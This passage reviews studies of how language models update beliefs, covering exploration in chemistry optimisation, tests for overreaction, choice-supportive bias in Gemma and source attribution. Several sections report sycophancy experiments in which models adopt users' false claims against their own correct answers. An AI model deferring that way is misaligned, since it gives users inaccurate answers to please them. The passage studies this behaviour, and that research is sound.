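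*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent language models on this job, using seven chemical and biological datasets. In one task, the models looked for the best reaction conditions among 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst and affect how it behaves), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. They chose five experiments in each of ten rounds, and the results came from a table of existing measurements.

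The language models were compared with statistical methods that predict the result of every untested combination, estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, and use both to choose the next batch. The language models beat the best of these methods on two datasets, but no version of them clearly beat the average statistical method across all seven. The language models searched too small a part of the possible combinations. Either of the chemist's mistakes could cause this, since the search stays narrow whether the chemist keeps testing the old favourite or whatever resembles the first lucky result.

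### One search described three ways

Each task came in three versions, with the same underlying data but different amounts of background. One gave the real names of the ingredients and their chemical properties. Another kept most of the properties but replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1". In the last, which had no chemistry, the language models had to optimise an unknown function of options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

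Compared with the version without chemistry, including the real names and properties helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments. The 95 per cent interval was −0.2 to 2.6 batches, so the true benefit may be zero.

The versions also helped detect memorised text. On an eighth dataset, of crystals called perovskites, all the language models proposed one of the three best candidates in their first batch, before seeing any results. They stopped when generic labels replaced the names, and the researchers left this dataset out of the main analysis.

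In the reaction task, prior knowledge misled GPT-5.4. The best ligand, CgMe-PPh, never appears in two large collections of training text, while a better-known rival, X-Phos, appears 435 times. GPT-5.4 used CgMe-PPh in 48.5 per cent of its experiments when the task contained no chemistry, 22.3 per cent with generic labels and 5.6 per cent with real names. With real names, it used X-Phos in 63.3 per cent. Qwen3.5 showed a similar pattern, but the other three language models did not significantly neglect the best ligand. A language model can therefore rely too heavily on a particular piece of prior knowledge, whatever the average tendency is.

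### Two measures of belief

To find out how the language models responded to results in general, Akke and colleagues measured the models' beliefs after each batch. They used two methods, on six of the seven datasets.

To measure stated beliefs, the researchers had another language model read the reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, and estimate the probability that each option belonged to the best combination. They calculated action beliefs from how often each option appeared in the proposed batch, mixed with an even spread over all the options. If all five experiments used X-Phos, for example, the action belief for X-Phos would be 6/17, or about 0.35, and the action belief for each of the other 11 ligands would be 1/17.

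The two measures had a correlation of 0.76. They aren't fully independent, because the judge could often see the chosen experiments in the trace. But the judge wasn't simply copying them, since in 35 per cent of batches, an option it rated most likely was missing from the batch. Options chosen without a stated reason also received an average probability of only 0.14, against 0.32 for those chosen with one.

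### What a Bayesian reasoner can't predict

A Bayesian reasoner's confidence is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. If the reasoner expected the next results to raise its confidence in X-Phos, it should have raised that confidence already. Both tests that Akke and colleagues used check for departures from the martingale property, and neither requires knowing which ligand is best.

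One test comes from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. It fits a line through many pairs of beliefs and later changes:

change in belief = constant + slope × current belief

The slope is zero for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise. Akke and colleagues interpret this as overreaction, since new data keep overturning the reasoner's earlier beliefs.

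The other test, from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For the probability p assigned to a single statement, movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p).

Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and judges the chance that both will be heads. The belief starts at 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time the first toss is tails, the belief drops to 0, and the movement is 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise the belief rises to 0.5 and then moves to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the two tosses remove.

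This equality holds for any kind of evidence. If a belief goes from p to p′ in one step, algebra gives

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

For a Bayesian reasoner, p′ equals p on average, so the average difference is zero. A positive average means the reasoner changes its mind more than it learns, which suggests overreaction, and a negative average suggests entrenchment. Akke and colleagues summed the same quantities over all the options.

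### Noise that looks like a change of mind

Errors in measuring beliefs distort both tests, much as noise distorted the forecast regressions. If the judge happens to read a belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, even if the belief hasn't changed. For a rational agent with independent errors, the slope is

slope = −error variance ÷ (variance of true beliefs + error variance)

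If true beliefs have a variance of 0.04 and the errors a variance of 0.01, the slope is −0.01 ÷ 0.05 = −0.2, so a perfectly rational agent would appear to overreact. The errors would also add 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to the excess movement in each step.

Akke and colleagues corrected the slope by using an earlier reading. Suppose the judge reads a belief on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. An error on Tuesday affects both Tuesday's belief and the change from Tuesday to Wednesday, which creates the false slope. An error on Monday affects neither. The researchers therefore measured how Monday's reading varies with the later change, and divided by how it varies with Tuesday's reading:

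corrected slope = covariance(Monday, change after Tuesday) ÷ covariance(Monday, Tuesday)

They estimated the extra movement from the tendency of consecutive changes to cancel out, and subtracted it. Real overreaction followed by a reversal also produces this pattern, so the correction is more likely to hide overreaction than to create a false appearance of it.

They checked both corrections on a simulated Bayesian agent, after adding about as much noise as they had found in the judge's readings. The corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

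### Overreaction in every version

After these corrections, all five language models still appeared to overreact in all three versions of the tasks, whether the researchers used stated beliefs or action beliefs. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the first results overwrite most of the prior belief and that their findings rule out entrenchment.

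There is good evidence that the measured beliefs were unstable, but the conclusion depends on what the measurements captured. Large movement in beliefs after the first batch isn't a mistake in itself, since someone who starts with no data may learn most from the first results. The relevant measure is how much the movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty, and this excess has a puzzling feature in the version without chemistry.

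A rational agent with no reason to prefer "Lamborghini" to any other car should begin by treating all the cars as equally likely. The movement test always gives exactly zero when the starting belief is even, however much the belief then changes. (In the formula for a single statement, 2p − 1 is zero when p is one half.) Yet Akke and colleagues found excess movement at every step in this version too, so the measured starting beliefs must have been uneven. The language models may have formed groundless preferences, or the judge may have interpreted arbitrary picks as beliefs, since the models had to pick some options for their first batch. The corrected slope can't distinguish these explanations, because it needs an earlier reading and the first update has none.

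The corrections also assume that the judge's errors are independent from one step to the next, which would be false if the judge always exaggerated. Suppose a language model gives X-Phos a probability of 0.8, the judge reads this as 0.94, and a decisive experiment follows. If the language model is rational, then in 80 per cent of cases its belief will rise to 1, and in the rest it will fall to 0, for an average of 0.8. The judge's readings will therefore drop by 0.14 on average, which looks like overreaction.

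Akke and colleagues suspect exaggeration by either the judge or the language models, because the stated probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.29. But that figure is hard to interpret. The probabilities had to add up to 1 across the options for each ingredient, while the researchers counted about a third of all options as good. With 20 amino acids to choose from, the average probability is 0.05 and about 0.33 of the options are good, so a gap of 0.28 would appear even without exaggeration.

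Action beliefs have a different problem, because they can fall without any loss of confidence. A chemist who has tested X-Phos thoroughly may try another ligand to learn something new, and this would lower the action belief in X-Phos. Calculating action beliefs from the statistical methods' choices as well would show how much of the apparent overreaction comes from treating choices as beliefs.

### Too much weight on data or too little on knowledge

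Even if the overreaction is real, neither test identifies its cause. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use a formula by the economist David Grether that separates two possibilities. Written for odds, it is

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

A Bayesian reasoner has α = β = 1. A reasoner with β above 1 gives new evidence too much weight, as someone overconfident in its precision would. A reasoner with α below 1 gives prior knowledge too little weight, which is a form of limited attention.

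Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that X-Phos is the best ligand, and a new result favours the opposite conclusion by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives even odds, a probability of 0.5. With β = 1.5, the new odds are 4 × 1/8, or 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33. With α = 0.5, they are 2 × 1/4, which is also 1 to 2.

Augenblick and Rabin show how to distinguish overweighting evidence from neglecting prior knowledge when the correct Bayesian beliefs are known. In their examples, someone who overweights evidence ends up too certain, while someone who neglects prior knowledge ends up not certain enough. Applying this to the laboratory tasks would require a standard for how certain the language models should have been after each batch.

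An inability to do the calculation is a less likely cause. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested belief updating with an invented protein-classification task. Language models generally broke Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. The task specified how likely each result was for each kind of protein. Chemists aren't given these probabilities, so a language model working on a chemistry problem has to judge for itself how much one good yield reveals about a ligand, and it can misjudge this even if its arithmetic is perfect.

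### Does the setting explain the disagreement?

He and colleagues had found the opposite error. They asked six language models to reason about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A judge rated the belief expressed at successive points in the reasoning. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of language model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers.

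They didn't correct for noise, but independent errors push the slope down, so such errors can't explain positive slopes. A different measurement problem could explain them. People often begin reasoning cautiously and state their conclusion firmly, and a language model may do the same. If its belief is 0.80 throughout but the judge scores the cautious opening at 0.77, and beliefs below one half follow the same pattern in reverse, the slope is about 0.11 even though no belief has changed. The three negative slopes are also odd, since all came from prompts that told the language models to stick to their initial views.

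Akke et al. suggest that the setting explains the difference. He et al. studied reasoning without new external evidence, so there was nothing to weigh against existing opinions. In the laboratory tasks, each batch brought new results.

Studies of people suggest that the strength of the evidence matters too. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people to guess between two equally likely answers after seeing a single signal with a stated probability of being right. People reacted too strongly to signals that were less than about 64 per cent reliable and too weakly to more reliable ones. The fitted formula predicts that someone who should be 55 per cent confident after a signal will be about 56.5 per cent confident, and someone who should be 90 per cent confident will be about 83 per cent confident. Akke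 and colleagues report that language models also overreact to weak signals in card-drawing tasks. A few results from a huge search space could count as weak evidence, but the researchers did not vary how informative the results were.

Working from data alone doesn't always lead to overreaction, either. When Bini and colleagues repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' forecasting experiment with language models, the smaller models overestimated persistence, but the larger ones came close to the true value.

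Other studies found underreaction. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play repeated games against an opponent of one of two types. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to estimate the opponent's likely type from the models' internal activity, then compared each change in the estimate with the change Bayes' rule required. In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates began at about the right size and became too small in later rounds.

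This could happen if the language model tracks the share of rounds in which the opponent chose each action. The twentieth move can change that share by at most a twentieth, whereas under Bayes' rule a given move always shifts the log odds by the same amount. The error would then come from using an average instead of a running total, not from loyalty to prior knowledge.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, also found updates that were too small, between 30 and 48 per cent of the required size, in base models with up to 15 billion parameters. Noise is a plausible cause, because they calculated the required change from the probability that each model gave to a piece of text, and random errors in that calculation flatten the fitted line. Noise therefore looks like underreaction in this test, but like overreaction in the tests that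 Akke and colleagues used.

| Study | What arrives between measurements | How the researchers measured belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Further reasoning only | Judge reads the reasoning | Entrenchment |
| Akke and colleagues | 3 to 10 experimental results | Judge reads the reasoning, or choices | Overreaction |
| Augenblick and colleagues (people) | One signal of stated reliability | Reported probability | Overreaction to weak signals, underreaction to strong ones |
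| Sobotka and colleagues | One move by an opponent | Internal activity | About right at first, then underreaction |
| Imran and colleagues | One sentence | Probability of a text | Underreaction |

The setting may well explain the disagreement, but these studies can't show it, because they also differ in their language models and measures. The best evidence that rich prior knowledge alone doesn't produce entrenchment comes from the three versions of the laboratory tasks, which varied the amount of prior knowledge while keeping the measures the same. The apparent overreaction remained. To test the effect of new data, researchers could ask one language model to reason twice about the same reaction, giving it new results before the second attempt in half of the trials. If Akke and colleagues are right, the corrected slope should be positive without the results and negative with them.

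### Unwilling or unable to explore

The language models rarely tested an unpromising combination just because they knew little about it, as good experimenters sometimes do. Models that reasoned before answering chose experiments closer to earlier ones than any statistical method did, except one designed to change a single ingredient of the best combination so far. This narrow search may mean that they were not trying to explore, or that they tried and failed.

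Akke and colleagues favour inability to explore as the explanation. The language models mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning traces, and 94 per cent of their exploratory ideas involved at least one option that they went on to test. But the strength of their stated intention to explore was almost unrelated to how unusual their chosen combinations were or how far these lay from earlier ones, and only weakly related to how many new options they covered. Adding a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty left all three measures of exploration essentially unchanged.

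The language models may also have understood "exploring" differently from the researchers. A chemist might naturally try a new ligand while keeping the base, solvent, temperature and concentration the same, and a language model could reasonably count that as exploration. By the researchers' measure, though, the new experiment differs from the earlier one in only one of five respects. Asking for combinations that differ in at least three respects would show whether the models can explore once the meaning is clear.

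The strongest evidence comes from changing the information given to the language models. Some worked as agents with a statistical tool that could recommend experiments and accounted for uncertainty, which moved them about halfway towards the statistical methods that seek out uncertain candidates. When the researchers also removed the list of past results from the prompt, the agents avoided uncertainty no more than a standard statistical method does, and their intentions matched their choices more closely. Akke and colleagues call the underlying problem "context-stickiness", meaning that language models cluster their choices around the experiments already in the prompt.

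Removing the list also meant switching off some of the tool's filters, but a check with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed that the list mattered far more. The recovery was only partial when measured by the distance between new and earlier experiments. With real names, removing the list closed only about a third of the gap to a statistical method that favours uncertain candidates. Removing it also didn't reliably improve the final results, so staying close to earlier experiments wasn't always a mistake.

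It is also unclear whether the change restored the language model's own ability to explore. Without the list, the agents depended on the tool for information about past results. An agent that wanted to explore could select a setting that favours uncertain candidates and let the tool find them. Its choices would then match its intentions even if the language model was no better at finding unfamiliar combinations.

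Context-stickiness also resembles copying from the prompt, which predicts different behavior from overreaction. False outcomes should badly mislead a language model that draws too much from results, but hardly affect one that stays near the listed combinations whatever their results. Akke and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which language models did no worse when randomly shuffled outcomes replaced the real ones. They use stickiness to explain this result, but they also say that stickiness appears as overreaction to data, and the two claims are hard to reconcile. Shuffling the outcomes in their own tasks would show whether copying or overreaction is closer to the truth. Another test would add a list of combinations without outcomes, since a language model that copies should also choose combinations near those.

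### What reasoning traces can show

Much of this evidence relies on the traces that the language models wrote. The traces do contain information about the models' choices, since the models usually tested options described there as promising, at rates of about 80 to 90 per cent, and seldom tested those described as ones to avoid. Different judges also largely agreed about what the traces meant, but this shows only that the text is clear, not that it describes the process behind the choice.

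The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence of a sincere wish to explore than it seems. The prompts told the language models to "maximize discovery potential" and asked them to explain their strategy, so talk of exploration may partly echo the instructions. The claim that the language models act on their intentions is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's treatment of CgMe-PPh, a ligand it often described as a potentially valuable target for exploration and then did not test.

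Reasoning traces can also leave out information. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes of language models' internal activity identified hidden facts about a game more accurately than the models' reports did in four of five comparisons. The reports were answers to direct questions rather than reasoning traces, but the result shows that a model's internal activity can contain information missing from its output.

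Changing the reasoning would be more informative than reading it. Researchers could edit a trace by deleting or inserting a passage about exploring, then let the language model continue from there. The next batch should change if the passage helps determine the choice, so if the batch stays the same, the passage probably had little effect.

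## Sticking to a first answer: overconfidence, copying or self-consistency

Researchers can edit a language model's earlier answers as well as its reasoning. This helps them study why language models in conversation sometimes stick to a wrong answer and sometimes abandon a right one as soon as someone objects. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both errors in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked the same question twice and controlled whether the language model could see its first answer.

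### Hiding the first answer

Their main experiment tested Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, on the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak's is 16.8 or 25.3. After Gemma answered, a second prompt repeated the question and added advice supposedly from another language model. The prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50 per cent (no better than guessing) to 100 per cent, and gave its answer, which either agreed or disagreed with Gemma's. In a neutral condition, the characters "xx" replaced the adviser's answer. The researchers invented the adviser so that they could choose its answers and accuracy freely.

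In half of the trials, the second prompt included Gemma's first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced that answer too. This comparison is impossible with people, because they remember what they have just said. A language model has only the text in its input, so deleting the answer there removes it completely. The researchers still have a record of the answer and of Gemma's confidence in it.

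To measure confidence, the researchers compared the logits of "a" and "b" at the point where Gemma named its choice. Confidence computed directly from the logits was too high for Gemma's accuracy, so they divided the logits by 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 separate questions. For example, if the logit of "b" is 5 higher, the standard formula gives a confidence of 99 per cent, and dividing by 3.3 first lowers this to 82 per cent. Gemma answered about 76 per cent of the questions correctly.

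A logit shows how strongly a language model prefers an answer, which may not match how likely that answer is to be right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two match, using simple visual judgments such as comparing the contrast of two patches. As the evidence gets stronger, confidence should rise for correct answers but fall for errors, because when the evidence is strong, an error happens only if something pushes the judgment just past the boundary. The logits followed this pattern. However, the model was not shown an earlier answer in these tasks. If a model tends to repeat a letter from its prompt, that tendency raises the letter's logit just as confidence would, so the logit alone can't separate the two.

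### The effect of seeing the answer

Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 13.1 per cent of trials when the first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. The table shows these rates by type of advice. Excess confidence is Gemma's final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence a Bayesian reasoner would have after the same advice.

| Advice | Answers changed, hidden | Answers changed, visible | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, visible |
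|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | About 12% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Supporting | Near 0% | 0% | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.300 | 0.086 |

(The figure of 12 per cent is calculated here from the overall average.)

The hidden condition with neutral advice checks for noise. Asking again changed some answers, partly because Gemma sampled them at a temperature of 1, but average confidence stayed almost the same. When its first answer was visible, Gemma never changed it without opposing advice, so its accuracy could not have improved, yet its confidence rose by 21 percentage points.

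Gemma was overconfident by this measure, but that describes the error without explaining it. One possible cause is that Gemma treated its own answer as independent evidence. If its initial confidence was 75 per cent, and it treated the visible answer as independent advice with 75 per cent accuracy, its odds would rise from 3:1 to 9:1, or 90 per cent confidence. This would account for most of the rise in its confidence.

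Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it. They also found it in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) reports that the bias varies greatly with the prompt's wording and grows when language models perceive that they are in control.

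### Copying the visible letter

The researchers tested whether Gemma was only repeating the letter in the prompt by giving it a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even. In some trials they replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these planted answers, compared with 8.8 per cent of its own correct answers, so its final answers also depended on the question.

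This is good evidence against blind copying, but a partial tendency to repeat the letter could produce the same results. Suppose that showing a letter in the prompt raises its logit by 7. On a latitude question where Gemma is 75 per cent sure, its preferred answer leads by about 3.6 logits. Showing that answer would increase the lead to 10.6 and the confidence to 96 per cent, which matches the observed rise of 21 points. In the even-number task, the correct answer might lead by 12 logits, so adding 7 to the planted letter's logit would not overturn it.

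A harder test would swap the labels when the question appears again, so that 25.3 becomes option "a". Suppose Gemma had first answered "b" for 25.3. It would now choose "b" (16.8) if it were copying the letter, and "a" (25.3) if it were sticking to its answer.

### Facts in the prompt

Gemma may also give more weight to information in the prompt than to information learned in training. To test this, the researchers put the latitudes in the prompt along with the first answer, using 400 invented cities with four-letter names so that Gemma could not rely on training. Its accuracy was 76 per cent, about the same as before. If the explanation were right, the bias should have disappeared, but Gemma still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2 per cent) than when it was hidden (33.2 per cent).

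The test rules out a general preference for the prompt over stored knowledge. It doesn't show that Gemma treated everything in the prompt alike, because one short answer just before the final question is much easier to use than the right entry in a list of 400. Gemma may have relied on its earlier answer to avoid searching the list again. That would be a form of limited attention, with the first answer as the default. If so, repeating the relevant latitude at the end of the prompt should weaken the bias.

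### Whose answer is it?

In another test, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model of similar size. The bias disappeared: Gemma changed 33.2 per cent of visible answers and 31.3 per cent of hidden ones. This is better evidence against copying than the even-number task, because the prompt still contained the same letter for Gemma to copy. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency.

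But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the original prompt made no such remark about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the answer because of this remark, not because another model gave it. The answer had no effect at all, which is suspicious because Gemma readily followed the fictitious adviser.

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight language models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then attributed a different position to the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o preferred the new position to its original choice in 91 per cent of trials when it was presented as GPT-4o's previous answer, 44 per cent when it was presented as the user's and 17 per cent when it was presented as another AI's. GPT-4o had never chosen these positions, so its existing preferences can't explain the difference.

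The wording also mattered in ways that attachment to one's own answer doesn't explain. On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o's rate fell from 81 to 13 per cent when the researchers removed the word "your" from "Note that your previous answer was". Removing "Note that" but keeping "your" reduced it to 24 per cent. Moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so small changes in wording may affect answers to them more than answers to questions about latitude.

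Wang and Koch then argued for GPT-4o's original choice. If attachment makes a model keep its answer, GPT-4o should have kept planted positions attributed to itself more often than the others, but it kept about 24 per cent whatever the source. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because it includes only the positions GPT-4o had adopted. It rarely adopted one attributed to another AI, and those few may have been unusually attractive.

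A convention of dialogue could also explain the attribution results. Speakers seldom contradict what they have just said unless someone objects. Language models learn from such conversations, so they may keep an earlier answer because conversations usually continue that way. Attributing the answer to someone else would remove that reason to keep it. This convention could be how self-consistency arises in language models. It would be a rival explanation only if it changed what a model says without changing the model's estimate of the answer.

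Kumaran and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these possibilities, because the logits it uses to measure confidence also determine the next word. Researchers could instead ask Gemma for the latitude of a town next to Ban Pa Sak. If the first answer changed Gemma's estimate of Ban Pa Sak's latitude, its estimate for the neighbouring town should shift too, whereas a convention of repeating oneself would not require that. Researchers could also have a language model continue a conversation between two strangers. If the model follows the convention, it should make either speaker stick to an earlier answer.

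There is some evidence that the form of a dialogue matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that language models judge text more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation, while telling them that they wrote it makes little difference. Kumaran and colleagues, however, apparently left the answer in Gemma's own turn and changed only the description of who had given it, which was enough to cancel the effect.

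### Too much weight on opposing advice

The other main finding concerns how far advice moved Gemma's confidence. Suppose Gemma is 80 per cent sure of "b", which is odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy chooses "a". The adviser chooses "a" 70 per cent of the time when "a" is right and 30 per cent of the time when "b" is right, so Bayes' rule gives

new odds of "b" = 4 × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) = 1.71

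In this example, Bayes' rule would lower the confidence from 80 to 63 per cent after opposing advice, a drop of 17 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount after such advice. In the example, that would be a drop of 43 points, to 37 per cent, and Gemma would switch to "a". After supporting advice, the ratio was only 1.095. Bayes' rule would raise the confidence from 80 to 90 per cent, and Gemma would raise it to 91.

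These ratios make the asymmetry look larger than it is. A model that is 80 per cent confident can lose 80 points of confidence but gain only 20. If Gemma treated the adviser as 87 per cent accurate in both cases, its confidence would change by about 2.5 times the Bayesian amount after opposing advice but only 1.6 times after supporting advice. Overrating the adviser can therefore create an asymmetry even if the model isn't especially sensitive to disagreement. However, the measured ratio for supporting advice was well below 1.6, so some real asymmetry probably remains.

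When the adviser was only guessing, Gemma still switched to the adviser's answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77 per cent. A Bayesian reasoner would have ignored the advice. Overweighting the evidence can't explain this, because worthless evidence has a strength of 1 in Grether's formula, and raising 1 to any power β leaves it unchanged. Neglecting prior knowledge can't explain it either, because that pulls confidence towards 50 per cent without reversing the preference.

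Copying is a plausible explanation, since the adviser's letter was the only answer in the prompt when Gemma's own was hidden. Gemma may also have misread the description of the adviser. The prompt described it as a model trained on "exactly the same dataset", which could suggest expertise despite the stated accuracy. To test for copying, researchers could leave out the adviser and mention the letter for an unrelated reason, such as a file name.

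Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, with ratios of 3.40 and 2.44. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because its confidence fell by 15 points when its first answer was hidden and the advice was neutral. With opposing advice, its confidence was 31 points too low, and up to half of that shortfall may have come from asking the question again.

### Sycophancy as a rival

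Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. Post-training may encourage it, because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kumaran and colleagues accept that sycophancy could help explain Gemma's response to opposing advice, but they give three reasons why it doesn't fit their results on its own. They say sycophancy normally involves giving too much weight to both supporting and opposing advice, whereas Gemma mainly overweighted opposing advice. Gemma also switched answers less often when it was confident and when it could see its own answer.

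The unequal room for gains and losses weakens the argument from asymmetry. The argument also depends on a sycophant reacting as strongly to agreement as to opposition, although someone who already agrees has little reason to change their view. The link with confidence isn't decisive, because a sycophant might defer more when unsure. The visible answer raised confidence even when nobody had offered an opinion, which is much harder to reconcile with sycophancy. But this only shows that sycophancy can't explain the choice-supportive bias, so sycophancy could still explain the overreaction to opposing advice.

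*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports more recent experiments that varied who made a claim. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions the models had answered correctly. The models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. A user's unsupported claim had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party's. But it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is evidence against the explanation that the models seek the user's approval.

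The model that deferred less to users also deferred less to more credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and did so for more credible sources 27 per cent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues removed a small set of weights that supported deference to users in open language models, and the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Deferring to users and accepting reliable corrections therefore seem to share part of their mechanism.

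Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, found that attributing an opinion to the user affects some language models more than others. They compared the models' probability estimates when the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. For GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion raised the log odds by 0.323, and attributing it to the user added only a further 0.075. For Llama 3.2 3B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect, and attributing it to the user added a further 0.624. Sycophancy is thus a better explanation of the shift for Llama 3.2 3B than for GPT-4o mini.

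The stated source of a wrong message sometimes has little effect on how often a model errs. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini received wrong messages about questions it could answer correctly alone. The model gave a wrong answer in 27 per cent of cases when the message was labelled as coming from a "teammate", 25 per cent when it was labelled as coming from an "unverified tool" and 28 per cent when it had no label, compared with 2 per cent when there was no message. Deference to a particular source can't explain such similar rates across the three labelling conditions, but copying and excessive trust in the message both can.

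### Four regressions and a new subject

Kumaran and colleagues also compared four formal accounts of Gemma's final confidence on difficult four-option factual questions. Account A used only Gemma's initial confidence. Account B added the advice, and Account C added whether the first answer was visible. Account D weighted opposing and supporting advice separately, and let the weight of opposing advice depend on whether the first answer was visible.

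Leave-one-out prediction estimates how well an account fitted to all the other answers predicts the remaining one. On this measure, where higher is better, D scored 17,036 and C scored 14,614, a difference far larger than the standard errors of about 200. D also closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on multiple-choice mathematics questions without being refitted.

The comparison shows that the visibility of the first answer and the direction of the advice help predict Gemma's responses. It gives little evidence of why, because none of the four accounts represents copying, sycophancy or Bayesian updating with an overrated adviser. A tendency to copy letters would also make visibility a useful predictor, and it would carry over to mathematics if the second prompt had the same format. D's advantage may also partly reflect how the researchers scaled the advice. Their published formula runs from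 0 to 1 for supporting advice but from 0 to −3 for opposing advice, so a single weight fits both poorly.

A more informative rival would add the log odds from Gemma's initial confidence, the log odds from the advice, and a fixed bonus for every answer visible in the prompt. If it predicted new answers as well as D did, there would be less need to assume a separate drive for self-consistency.

### Newer language models

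Kumaran and colleagues keep both main conclusions in the 2026 version of their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. But experiments with newer language models suggest that they are less influenced by their earlier answers. In Wang and Koch's study, three older models adopted a planted position in 80 to 100 per cent of trials when the prompt presented it as their own previous answer. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 12 to 42 per cent. All five still adopted positions attributed to themselves more often than those attributed to another AI, although the gap was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4.

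*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested separately how language models rate an answer and whether they correct it. Across 40 versions of language models, the models rated the same answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them instead of another model. In a separate test, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer, regardless of which model the prompt attributed it to. These questions, like the even-number task, may have been too easy to reveal a difference, but the result shows that rating an answer slightly higher need not stop a model from correcting it.

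In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) studied how confidence changes when a conversation continues without opposing advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions and then received four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Claude's stated confidence fell by an average of 3.2 points, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini's by 0.1. Only Claude's change was statistically significant, and nearly all of it came from open-ended questions.

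The study asked each language model only 15 questions in the multi-turn condition, five of them open-ended. It measured confidence as the models stated it in words, so its results aren't directly comparable with Gemma's logits. On factual questions, stated confidence was already between about 98 and 100 per cent, which left almost no room for a choice-supportive bias to raise it.

Harshavardhan also concludes that seeing its earlier answers keeps a model's calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, from improving naturally. When Gemini received the same question repeatedly in separate conversations, its calibration error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 after the first attempt. But Gemini had no record of the earlier attempts, so it could not have learned from them. The drop must come from chance or from how the study measured calibration, so it is not evidence of what Gemini would have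 done if its earlier answers had been hidden.

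## Choosing between a cheaper and a better product: does context shift attention

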